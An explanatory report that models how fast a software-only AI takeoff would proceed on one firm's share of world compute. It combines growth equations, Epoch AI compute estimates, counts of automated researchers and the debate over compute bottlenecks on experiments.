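# How Fast Would a Software-Only AI Takeoff Be on One Firm's Share of World Compute?

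## What does it mean to run a software-only takeoff on one firm's compute?

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise far faster than they have so far. In a software-only takeoff, the whole rise comes from better algorithms, data and training methods, while the stock of chips stays fixed. The mathematician I. J. Good described the underlying idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could design a better one. Researchers have since put the idea into equations that include compute, the computing power AI developers need to train models, run them and try out new methods. Some modellers use the whole world's compute in these equations, although no developer has that much.

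### The feedback loop

AI research is mostly done on a computer. Someone proposes a change to a training method, writes the code, runs a test and reads the result. Once an AI system can do this as well as a human researcher, its developer can run many copies at once, each serving as one automated researcher. If the copies find a way to run the same system on half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies, all of which can look for the next improvement. The copies might instead find a better way to train, so that the next system trained on those chips is more capable and does better research. In both cases, the research effort grows without additional chips.

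Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain that software deserves separate treatment because a developer can use a software improvement in further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They also list what slows this feedback loop. Ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Experiments need compute, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate. A large training run can also take three months or more, however many researchers there are.

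Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses "software" to mean more or less everything except the hardware, including a model's architecture, training algorithm, data, prompts, and scaffolding, which is the code around a model that lets it use tools or act as an agent. Some software improvements reduce the compute needed for an existing ability, and others produce an ability no earlier system had. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a developer who needs less compute for training can use the compute saved to train a larger and more capable model.

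A single quantity, the software level A, represents all of this. It measures how much a developer gets from a unit of compute, relative to a starting date when A = 1. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by A. If A rises to 10, a training run on the same chips for the same time produces a result as good as a run with ten times the chips and the old methods.

AI systems already do part of the work of developing better AI. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The simplest models of a takeoff start when that share reaches 100%.

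### Why the world is not one developer

A modeller who uses the world's compute as the research input is in effect assuming that one firm controls every AI chip, including those that choose which videos people see on Instagram, answer customers' questions, and train rival laboratories' models. The modeller is also assuming that every researcher has immediate access to every other researcher's findings. Two firms with a tenth of the world's compute each would make less research progress than one firm with a fifth, because they keep results from each other and solve the same problems twice.

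The compute share, s, is the fraction of the world's working AI compute that one firm can use. If the true share is 0.1, setting s = 1 overstates the input by a factor of 1 / 0.1 = 10. The world total is still useful as an upper bound, for a case in which all developers pool their chips and share what they learn, but it describes a race between firms poorly. The equation is needed to work out how far using the world total misstates the *pace* of progress, as opposed to the input.

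### The basic equation

The usual starting point comes from the economics of growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which technology advances at a pace that depends on the number of researchers and on how much they have already discovered:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Under full automation the researchers are AI systems, and their number depends on the chips available and on how efficiently the chips run them. For one firm with share s of world compute C, research labour is therefore L = sCA. Putting this into the first line gives the basic equation:

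**dA/dt = δ · (sC)^λ · A^(1+λ−β)**

The symbols have these meanings:

- dA/dt is the rate of change of the software level A.
- C is the world's working AI compute, which stays constant in a software-only takeoff.
- s is the firm's compute share, between 0 and 1.
- δ is a constant for the productivity of a researcher. It sets the overall scale.
- λ is the parallelization exponent, above 0 and at most 1. With λ = 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1 they fall short of that, since they duplicate work and have to wait for one another. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.
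- β is the difficulty exponent, above 0. The larger it is, the faster further improvements get harder to find as A rises. This is the fishing-out effect.

The exponent on A has three parts. The 1 alone would give steady exponential growth, λ raises the exponent through the feedback loop (a higher A means more automated researchers), and β lowers it.

The share s enters the equation only through (sC)^λ = s^λ · C^λ, so a firm with share s improves its software at s^λ times the pace that the whole world's compute would give at the same software level. If λ were 1, a firm with a tenth of the compute would go at a tenth of the pace. If λ were 0.5, a value chosen only for easy arithmetic, it would go at 0.1^0.5 ≈ 0.32 of the pace, and a step that takes one month at s = 1 would take about 3.2 months. Because s^λ multiplies the whole right-hand side, a smaller share stretches the curve of A in time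 without changing its shape, as long as C and s are constant.

This result assumes that both cases start from the same AI system. Effective compute is training compute times A. If two firms have equally good software and devote the same fraction of their chips to training, the one with a tenth of the chips has a tenth of the effective compute, and its model will be weaker. The factor s^λ compares two developers that each already have a system able to do the research. It leaves out any extra time the smaller one needed to get such a system.

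In this report, r always means λ/β, the returns to research, and r above 1 means that software progress speeds up without more compute. Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ = β, but they generally differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, λ/β = 1.5 while 1 + λ − β = 1.2. Using a value from one convention in the other would therefore give the wrong takeoff speed.

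The equation simplifies in other ways too. Ord's compute term covers only the compute devoted to AI self-improvement, which is less than a firm's total. If every developer spent the same fraction f on research, f would cancel out of any comparison between shares, because (f·s·C)^λ / (f·C)^λ = s^λ, but it would still affect the absolute pace. When A measures efficiency, Ord notes, the equation describes a "labour explosion", with more and more researchers of constant ability. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the automated researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But the equation has no separate term for experiments, which also need chips, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on that bottleneck mixed.

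### How much compute one firm has

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the conversion compares each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Real workloads may get less out of a chip than its specifications suggest.

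Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Not all of them were running, because a chip spends time in transit, in storage and in installation after its maker books the sale. If the lag is one quarter, the working stock was about 16 million. If it is two quarters, about 12 million. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had about 1.7 million, which Epoch AI gives as 10–15% of the working total. The lag accounts for most of that range:

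- one quarter: 1.7 / 16 ≈ 11%
- two quarters: 1.7 / 12 ≈ 14%

With no lag, the share would be 1.7 / 20 ≈ 8.5%. There is little evidence on the true lag. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year, which supports the shorter lags. But overheating racks delayed many installations of a new Nvidia chip by months in early 2025.

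The estimate of OpenAI's compute is firmer than most because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how the institute estimates the number of chips from power capacity, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first result.

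In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* extended the estimates to five developers. The first two columns of figures below are its estimates for December 2025. The last column is calculated from the 16 million working chips.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 million | 1.251–2.185 million | 10.9% |
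| Google DeepMind | 1.583 million | 1.008–2.549 million | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.190 million | 0.842–1.717 million | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 million | 0.606–1.638 million | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 million | 0.551–0.700 million | 3.8% |

So the leading firm had about a tenth of world compute, though it is not certain which firm led. OpenAI's interval alone runs from about 8% (1.251 / 16) to about 14% (2.185 / 16).

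These numbers all measure the compute that a developer uses, whoever owns it. Ownership is much more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of that is not available to a single research laboratory. Google rents out chips to other firms and uses many for its own products, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. But a firm that owns more compute than its laboratory uses could increase the laboratory's share without any new chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.42 million H100-equivalents in operation, or about 21% of the world's total (3.42 / 16). If Google broke its contracts and took the chips from its other products, it could in principle give DeepMind a fifth of the world's compute. A firm can also increase its share by renting. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed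 to rent an entire data centre of about 280,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceX, the parent company of a direct competitor.

A developer's share of world compute overstates how much it now uses for research, because some of that compute serves customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. That leaves roughly 5% of the world's working stock for research. In a takeoff, OpenAI could move the other half to research, but it would lose revenue.

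### Where 20% and 30% come from

No firm had 30% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The 30% case assumes further concentration, and the argument for it is based on growth rates. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock about tripled, so its share grew by a factor of about 4/3. If both rates held, OpenAI's share would rise from 10.9% to 20% after about 2.1 years (10.9 × (4/3)^2.1 ≈ 20), early in 2028, and to 30% after about 3.5 years, in the middle of 2029. Epoch AI runs the same naive calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Starting from 20%, the pair would double its share in 2.5 years and hold about 80% within five. Epoch AI does not present this as a forecast, and points out that the two firms' growth must slow once they have absorbed most of the supply, unless chip production accelerates.

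A more recent projection has compute concentrating faster. In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are together taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40–50% of that added in 2027. If nothing interrupts the trend, they would control most of the world's usable compute by late 2028. If their combined share were 60%, split evenly, each would have 30%.

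Patel's figures are an analyst's projection, and he names several obstacles to it. To absorb 70–80% of new compute in 2028, the two firms would have to pay perhaps $25–50 million per megawatt, up from $10–15 million now, and Google, Meta and Amazon would have to be willing to sell. Firms that hold back their best models for safety reasons also have less revenue to spend on compute. In 2026, the two firms' combined 30% of new compute averages about 15% each, so even by his figures neither is close to holding 30% of the total stock yet.

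### The four cases

These figures suggest four values of s. Each chip count is s times the working stock at the end of 2025, which was 16 million H100-equivalents. The pace is relative to the pace at s = 1 with the same software level.

| Share s | H100-equivalents | Relative pace | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million | 1 | The whole world as a single developer |
| 0.3 | 4.8 million | 0.3^λ | One of two dominant firms, if concentration continues |
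| 0.2 | 3.2 million | 0.2^λ | All of Google's working chips in one laboratory |
| 0.1 | 1.6 million | 0.1^λ | OpenAI or Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 |

The world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, so the chip counts will go out of date quickly. That growth doesn't affect the relative paces, because C cancels out of them.

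## How many automated researchers could one firm run?

The number of automated researchers a firm could run depends on how many tokens its chips can generate in a day and how many tokens a day of research takes. A token is the short piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model writes at each step. Both numbers are easiest to estimate for OpenAI, and the researcher counts for other compute shares can be calculated from OpenAI's.

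### Tokens per day and tokens per researcher

In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues put the capacity of OpenAI's inference compute, the part that runs models rather than training them, at around 10^13 tokens a day. For a researcher's day they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models wrote 5 × 10^5 tokens on average, in runs of up to eight hours. The division is short:

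10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, if the model were good enough. Chan and colleagues allow for the number of tokens per researcher-day being ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands.

The benchmark figure is the less certain of the two inputs. It measures how much the models wrote in the time they had, and they might need to write more or less than that to match eight hours of an expert's work.

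Chan and colleagues took the method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025). That study started from 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which 44%, or about 480,000, ran models for users. It assumed that these chips reached 5–30% of their peak speed, which allows about 10^25 operations a day, and that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, used 50–300 billion parameters for each token. At about two operations per parameter, each token took 100–600 billion operations, so the chips could generate roughly 10–100 trillion tokens a day. The study also estimated 20 trillion tokens a day from usage figures, based on 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages of 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as much again from business customers. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

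Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens in a worker's day in two ways, with very different results. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make 19 trillion tokens equal to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would use 0.8–8 million tokens, and the count falls to 2.4–24 million workers. The combined median was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These counts apply only to tasks that AI could already do.

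An older method, based on an estimate of the brain's computation, gives a much lower number. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, as Epoch AI assumes for the comparison, 10^25 operations a day would run about 100,000 brains. The token method seems the better guide, because nobody knows precisely how many operations a brain performs, and a language model need not do a task the way a brain does. But the token method still depends on how much compute today's models use for today's tasks.

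### From OpenAI to the four compute shares

Written out in full, the count of automated researchers is

**L = g · s · C · τ / θ**

where g is the fraction of the firm's compute that runs researchers, τ is the number of tokens one H100-equivalent generates in a day, and θ is the number of tokens in a researcher-day. This is the research labour L = sCA of the basic equation, with the software level A standing for the growth of τ/θ since the starting date. If two firms have the same model and the same g, their counts differ only by s.

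The proportionality depends on how companies serve models. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate a token, but one read can serve a whole batch of requests. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) shows that in the simplest case there is a best batch size. Smaller batches make each token more expensive, and larger ones only slow down every request, so an operator with more requests should start another copy of the model on other chips. A firm with a million chips can already fill thousands of these batches, so a firm with ten million pays no less per token.

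Dividing OpenAI's 20 million researchers by its 10–15% share of world compute at the end of 2025 gives a world total between about 1.3 × 10^8 (2 × 10^7 / 0.15) and 2 × 10^8 (2 × 10^7 / 0.10). The remaining rows multiply that total by s.

| Share s | Researchers, central estimate | With θ ten times higher or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–200 million | 13 million–2 billion |
| 0.3 | 40–60 million | 4–600 million |
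| 0.2 | 27–40 million | 2.7–400 million |
| 0.1 | 13–20 million | 1.3–200 million |

The token estimate and the 10–15% share come from slightly different dates. The estimate is based on a study of a firm with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, while the share is for a firm with 1.74 million. Correcting for this would raise every row by a factor of up to 1.74 / 1.1 ≈ 1.6.

That error is small compared with the uncertainty in θ. Going from a 10% firm to a 30% firm triples the number of researchers, while going from one end of the range for θ to the other changes it a hundredfold. A 10% firm whose model needs 50,000 tokens for a researcher-day has ten times as many researchers as the whole world would have at 5 million tokens. θ therefore matters more than s for estimating the absolute number. When comparing firms that run the same model, s matters more, because θ cancels out of the ratio.

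A separate calculation gives some support to the world total. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, could run Kimi K2.6, an open model roughly as capable as GPT-5. The answer depends heavily on how much text the model must keep in view. With 25,000 tokens of input per request the chips could write 6 billion tokens a second, and with 128,000 tokens only 500 million. If the other 60% of the world's chips do equally well and 44% of the total runs researchers, the longer requests give

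(5 × 10^8 / 0.4) × 86,400 × 0.44 / (5 × 10^5) ≈ 95 million researchers

and the shorter ones give twelve times as many, about 1.1 billion. The 130–200 million in the table lies between them, towards the long-request end. That seems the right end for research, in which a model has to keep code, results and earlier attempts in view. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion parameters per token, though, so a larger model would do worse on the same chips.

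### Many copies or fast copies

All these figures measure work done per day, and a firm can divide that work among more or fewer running copies. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate glossed over speed. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote about 35 tokens a second. A copy running at that speed around the clock writes 35 × 86,400 ≈ 3 million tokens a day, which is the daily work of about six researchers at 5 × 10^5 tokens each. About 3.3 million running copies would then do the work of the 20 million researchers.

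Copies can also run much faster. Suppose a firm with 30% of world compute replaces each of its 1,000 human researchers with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. It has 30,000 copies, and they do the thinking of 30,000 × 30 = 900,000 people. (This is well below the counts in the table, but round numbers make the choice easier to see.) A firm with 10% of world compute can afford a third of that, 300,000. If copies and speed trade one for one, its options at the two extremes are these:

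| Share s | Total, in human equivalents | Copies, if speed stays at 30× | Speed, if copies stay at 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 900,000 | 30,000 | 30× |
| 0.2 | 600,000 | 20,000 | 20× |
| 0.1 | 300,000 | 10,000 | 10× |

Suppose a problem needs 90 days of human thought, with each step depending on the one before. If the 10% firm keeps its copies fast, it solves the problem in three days, as the 30% firm does, but works on 10,000 such problems at a time instead of 30,000. If it keeps all 30,000 copies and slows them down, it works on as many problems as the 30% firm but takes nine days on each. The firm would usually do better to keep its copies fast, since the copies it gives up partly duplicate one another's work. It could also choose something in between, such as about 17,300 copies at 17.3 times human speed.

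Speed has a price, however, and so the trade is not really one for one. To write a token sooner, the operator splits the model across more chips, each of which then has less to read from memory. The chips must exchange results several times in every layer of the model, and these exchanges take longer as the group grows. In a simplified form that holds for large groups, Erdil gives the time per token as

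T ≈ 2a√n + m/n

where n is the number of chips in the group, m is the time one chip would need to read the whole model, and a is the network delay, which depends on the number of layers and on the hardware. The first term grows with n and the second shrinks, so there is a fastest possible speed, whatever the operator is willing to pay. Setting the derivative to zero gives a√n = m/n. At that point the network takes twice as long as the memory, and T = 3m/n. Since n chips are busy for that time, each batch uses 3m of chip time, compared with m at the cheapest setting. The fastest tokens cost three times as much as the cheapest.

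This version ignores limits on network bandwidth and the extra load from long inputs, so a threefold loss of output is probably too low an estimate for real research work. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, gives an example with a larger loss. A set of 1,000 hypothetical inference chips, equal to 100,000 H100s in processing power, could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Running 30 times as fast therefore cuts the number of copies by 99.8% and total output from 19.8 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, a loss of about 15-fold. Much of that loss comes from using batches of only ten requests, well below the best size under Erdil's model, so 15-fold is likely too high as a general estimate.

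When a firm short of compute slows its copies down, each token takes less compute, so the 10% firm that keeps 30,000 copies would run them somewhat faster than the 10× in the table. A firm that keeps its speed gets no such saving, so its number of copies falls in full proportion to its compute. Dean guesses that the leading firm of early 2027 would choose an intermediate speed, running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, around 20 times human thinking speed.

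### Would an expert-level model cost more to run?

Chan and colleagues assume that a system able to replace expert researchers costs about as much to run as current systems do. If it costs k times as much per researcher-day, every count above falls by a factor of k.

One reason to expect k to be above 1 when such a system first appears is that developers have often made models more capable by making them larger. Dean extrapolates from training budgets to a frontier model of about 10 trillion parameters in early 2027, compared with the 50–300 billion that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5. Arithmetic per token would rise by a factor of 33 to 200, and with nothing else changed, OpenAI's 20 million researchers would shrink to between 100,000 and 600,000. Dean's own count is far higher because he assumes chips that do much more work per second. Running 440 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model on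 one chip, at 45 tokens a second each, would take 440 × 45 × 2 × 10^13 ≈ 4 × 10^17 operations a second. That is about the most that a chip equal to 100 H100s could perform, even at low (4-bit) precision. Epoch AI's assumption that chips achieve 5–30% of their peak is closer to present practice.

Prices also support this, though more mildly. In its May 2026 study of inference capacity, Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.5 sold for 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, whose capabilities matched those of a frontier model from the previous August. Epoch AI guesses that half of GPT-5.5's price is gross margin, while Kimi's developer sells near cost. Without that margin, GPT-5.5 would still cost nearly four times as much to run.

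The number of tokens per researcher could rise too. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each use about 1 million output tokens per day, and that Apple allows some engineers a budget worth about 5 million. Chan and colleagues allot each automated researcher 5 × 10^5 per day, which looks low if human staff already use two to ten times as many while still doing much of the work themselves, although some of what staff generate is surely waste.

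But the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At that rate, a system that at first costs ten times too much would reach today's running cost in about eleven months (13^0.9 ≈ 10). Part of the past decline came from better and cheaper chips, which a software-only takeoff would have to do without, but automated researchers would be working on lowering the cost. A k of about ten at the start, falling within a year or so, seems a reasonable guess, and it would put OpenAI's first automated workforce nearer 2 million than 20 million.

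### How much of the compute would run researchers?

Reaching 20 million would also require the firm to run researchers on every inference chip, leaving none to serve customers. It might not want to do that, even if money were not a constraint.

Dean expects the leading firm to spend only a small part of its compute on running AI researchers: 1% in 2024, 3% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. The forecast's summary gives the share as 5–10%. Dean calls this breakdown a best guess, and it belongs to a scenario in which research is almost fully automated by late 2027. It is still a useful correction, because the token calculation has g at about 0.44. For OpenAI the count becomes

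- at 5%: 20 million × 0.05 / 0.44 ≈ 2.3 million
- at 10%: 20 million × 0.10 / 0.44 ≈ 4.5 million

The same correction leaves 15–45 million researchers for the whole world, 4.5–14 million for a 30% firm, 3–9 million for a 20% firm and 1.5–4.5 million for a 10% firm. Even the lowest figure, 1.5 million, is about 150 times the combined staff of the frontier laboratories, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000 in 2025, many of them not researchers. Reducing it to roughly that level would require assuming both ten times as many tokens per researcher-day and ten times as much compute per token (1.5 million / 100 = 15,000).

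In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, the firm gives 6% of its compute to running automated researchers and 35% to their experiments. He keeps the first share low because the firm would already have more research labour than it could use and too little compute to test its ideas, not because it would lack the chips to run more researchers.

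## How many experiments could one firm run?

Dean's forecast gives experiments about six times as much compute as it gives automated researchers, because an idea for a better training method is worth little until someone has tried it. To test whether a new kind of layer helps a model learn faster, a researcher has to train one model with it and another without it. Theory rarely predicts the result well enough for researchers to skip this test.

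Experiments and other exploratory work already take most of the compute that developers spend on research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. At all three, the final training runs of released models used less than half of research compute. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data and unreleased models.

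Other things equal, a firm with a tenth of the world's compute has a tenth of the world's experiment compute. Whether it can run only a tenth as many experiments depends on how large those experiments have to be.

### How large does an experiment have to be?

Some experiments are fixed-size, meaning they need the same amount of compute however much the firm owns. Examples include testing whether a faster way of multiplying matrices gives correct results, or whether a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training) beats the old one in a small model. The number of fixed-size experiments a firm can run is proportional to s.

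Own-scale experiments must be a fixed fraction of the firm's own largest training run. A firm about to commit most of its training chips to one model might first test the method at 1% of the full run's size. If it had a tenth as many chips, its largest run and its test would both be a tenth as big. The number of own-scale experiments therefore doesn't depend on s, but a firm with a smaller s learns how a method behaves at a smaller size.

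World-scale experiments must be as large as the largest run possible with all the world's compute, or a fixed fraction of that size. The number a firm can run is proportional to s, as with fixed-size experiments, but some are too large for a single firm to run at all.

Suppose every developer gives 20% of its chips to its largest training run, which takes 90 days, and 40% to experiments. These fractions are invented. A developer with all the world's compute in late 2025, which was 16 million working H100-equivalents, would have 0.4 × 16 million × 90 = 576 million chip-days for experiments and would use 0.2 × 16 million × 90 = 288 million on its largest run. The table gives the number of experiments of each kind that each firm could finish in the 90 days if it ran only that kind.

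| Share s | Fixed size (1,000 chips for 9 days) | 1% of the firm's own largest run | 1% of the world-scale run | Full world-scale run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | 200 | 200 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 19,200 | 200 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 12,800 | 200 | 40 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 6,400 | 200 | 20 | 0.2 |

A value of 0.2 means one experiment would take 90 / 0.2 = 450 days. Even if the 10% firm stopped everything else and used all 1.6 million of its chips, it would need 180 days. In a takeoff, the method under test would probably be obsolete by then.

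A firm has little reason to run world-scale experiments, though, because they would show how a method behaves in a training run too large for the firm to carry out. A method that helps only at that scale would be useful to a developer with s = 1, but a firm with 10% of world compute could not use it even if it knew of it. World-scale experiments matter mainly for interpreting models that set s = 1, which may include discoveries that no single firm could make or use.

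Better software also lets a firm run more experiments on models of a given ability, and doubling A doubles the number. A firm with 10% of the world's compute would match the world's starting number once A reached 10. The number of own-scale experiments doesn't rise, because the firm also uses its better software to make its largest run more capable, and the experiments then have to use more capable models too.

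### The ceiling in the constant-elasticity formula

Suppose a firm has far more automated researchers than it needs and cannot add chips. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), works out how fast it could go with a formula that economists use for production from two inputs:

**Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, all equal to 1 at the baseline. The weight α is the relative importance of compute, which Davidson sets at 0.5. The parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1 / (1 − ρ), so ρ = −0.2 gives σ ≈ 0.83.

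When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The labour term vanishes and leaves

Y → α^(1/ρ) · K

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) · K = 32K, so unlimited labour, however intelligent, would raise the pace to at most 32 times the baseline. The ceiling is proportional to K, so if the baseline is world compute, a firm with share s has a ceiling of 32s times the baseline pace. The table gives the ceiling for other values of ρ.

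| ρ | s = 1 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.57 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| −0.15 | 102 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 307 | 205 | 102 |

At ρ = −0.4, a firm with 10% of world compute and unlimited labour would be slower than the baseline. That value comes from an estimate for American manufacturing, which an earlier Epoch AI post had used to argue that a software-only takeoff would soon stall.

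Real firms would also be some way below the ceiling. The earlier estimate of 15–45 million automated researchers worldwide is 1,500–4,500 times the roughly 10,000 people who worked at frontier laboratories in 2025. With K = 1 and ρ = −0.2, that much labour gives a pace of 11–14. A firm with 10% of the world's compute would also have a tenth of the labour. Cutting both inputs to a tenth cuts Y to a tenth, so the firm's pace would be 1.1–1.4, barely above the baseline.

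These results depend on the baseline. If K = 1 stood for the firm's own present compute, its ceiling would be 32 whatever its share. The results also assume that K is raw compute, which suits fixed-size experiments. If K instead counts own-scale experiments, s cancels out and all four firms have the same ceiling.

### Reasons to doubt the ceiling

Davidson presents the formula as his opponents' best argument, then gives several reasons to distrust it, some of which concern the estimates of ρ. Economists' estimates run from about −1.2 to −0.15, but they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, and a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be nearer zero, possibly because firms need time to reorganize production around whichever input has become abundant. Fast automated researchers might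 reorganize in days or weeks.

Those studies also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster, as a takeoff would. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they concern the quality of workers, which the manufacturing estimates leave out.

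Davidson also finds the implied ceilings implausibly low. Very capable researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, run smaller ones and optimize every layer of the software, and he thinks all this together would probably speed up progress at least tenfold. He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, but concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He adds that some kinds of research need more compute than others. If large experiments become the obstacle, a firm can work on scaffolding or data instead, so one route with a high ceiling may be enough.

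For a firm with a small share, his most important argument is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. More efficient algorithms let a firm run more experiments on the same chips, so K doesn't have to stay fixed. For experiments on models of a given ability, the ceiling would be 32sA instead of 32s, and it would rise throughout the takeoff.

The obvious objection is that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter, and their number does not rise with A. Davidson answers that, if this were the constraint, software progress should have slowed over the past decade. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress did not slow. This answer is weaker for a single firm, because leading laboratories increased their total compute along with their training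 runs, and each may have kept running as many near-frontier experiments as before.

In a middle position, ρ = 0 and neither input can hold progress below a fixed ceiling. Ho and Whitfill use this version in a post for Epoch AI and put the exponent on compute at about 0.67, because they guess that compute takes 59–75% of research spending at frontier laboratories. Research effort is then K^0.67 · L^0.33, so experiments matter considerably more than researchers. A firm that loses nine-tenths of its experiment compute but none of its researchers keeps 0.1^0.67 ≈ 21% of its research effort, while one that loses nine-tenths of its researchers but none of its experiment compute keeps 0.1^0.33 ≈ 47%.

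### Evidence from four laboratories

All these values of ρ come from outside AI research or from a guess about spending. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of AI laboratories. Their panel covers DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, with 27 observations of one firm in one year. They assume that each firm chooses the cheapest mix of research compute K and staff H for the research it wants to do. If w is the wage and r the price of compute, the formula implies

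ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade. The more the firms increased their compute per employee in response, the larger σ is. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough for the ceiling to disappear. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

Their alternative version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments:

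E = x · (research compute / training compute)

The factor x allows for extrapolation from smaller runs. A firm that can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the full size has x = 1,000. With this change the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory the elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

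An invented example shows how the same data can give such different answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and firms respond by using 100 times as much per employee. Use has risen more than in proportion to the fall in price, so σ = ln 100 / ln 10 = 2. But suppose the largest training run has also grown 1,000-fold. An experiment the size of the largest run now costs 1,000 / 10 = 100 times as much relative to wages, and firms run 100 / 1,000 = 1/10 as many per employee. The price has risen 100-fold but use has fallen only 10-fold, so σ = ln 10 / ln 100 = 0.5.

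Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every firm in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also could not separate researchers from other staff in their headcounts.

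The estimate for raw compute is also unstable. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar in every check, but 0.89 is below 1, so with equal weights it would restore a ceiling, although a high one, at about 325 times the baseline. The near-frontier estimate stays near or below zero in all their checks.

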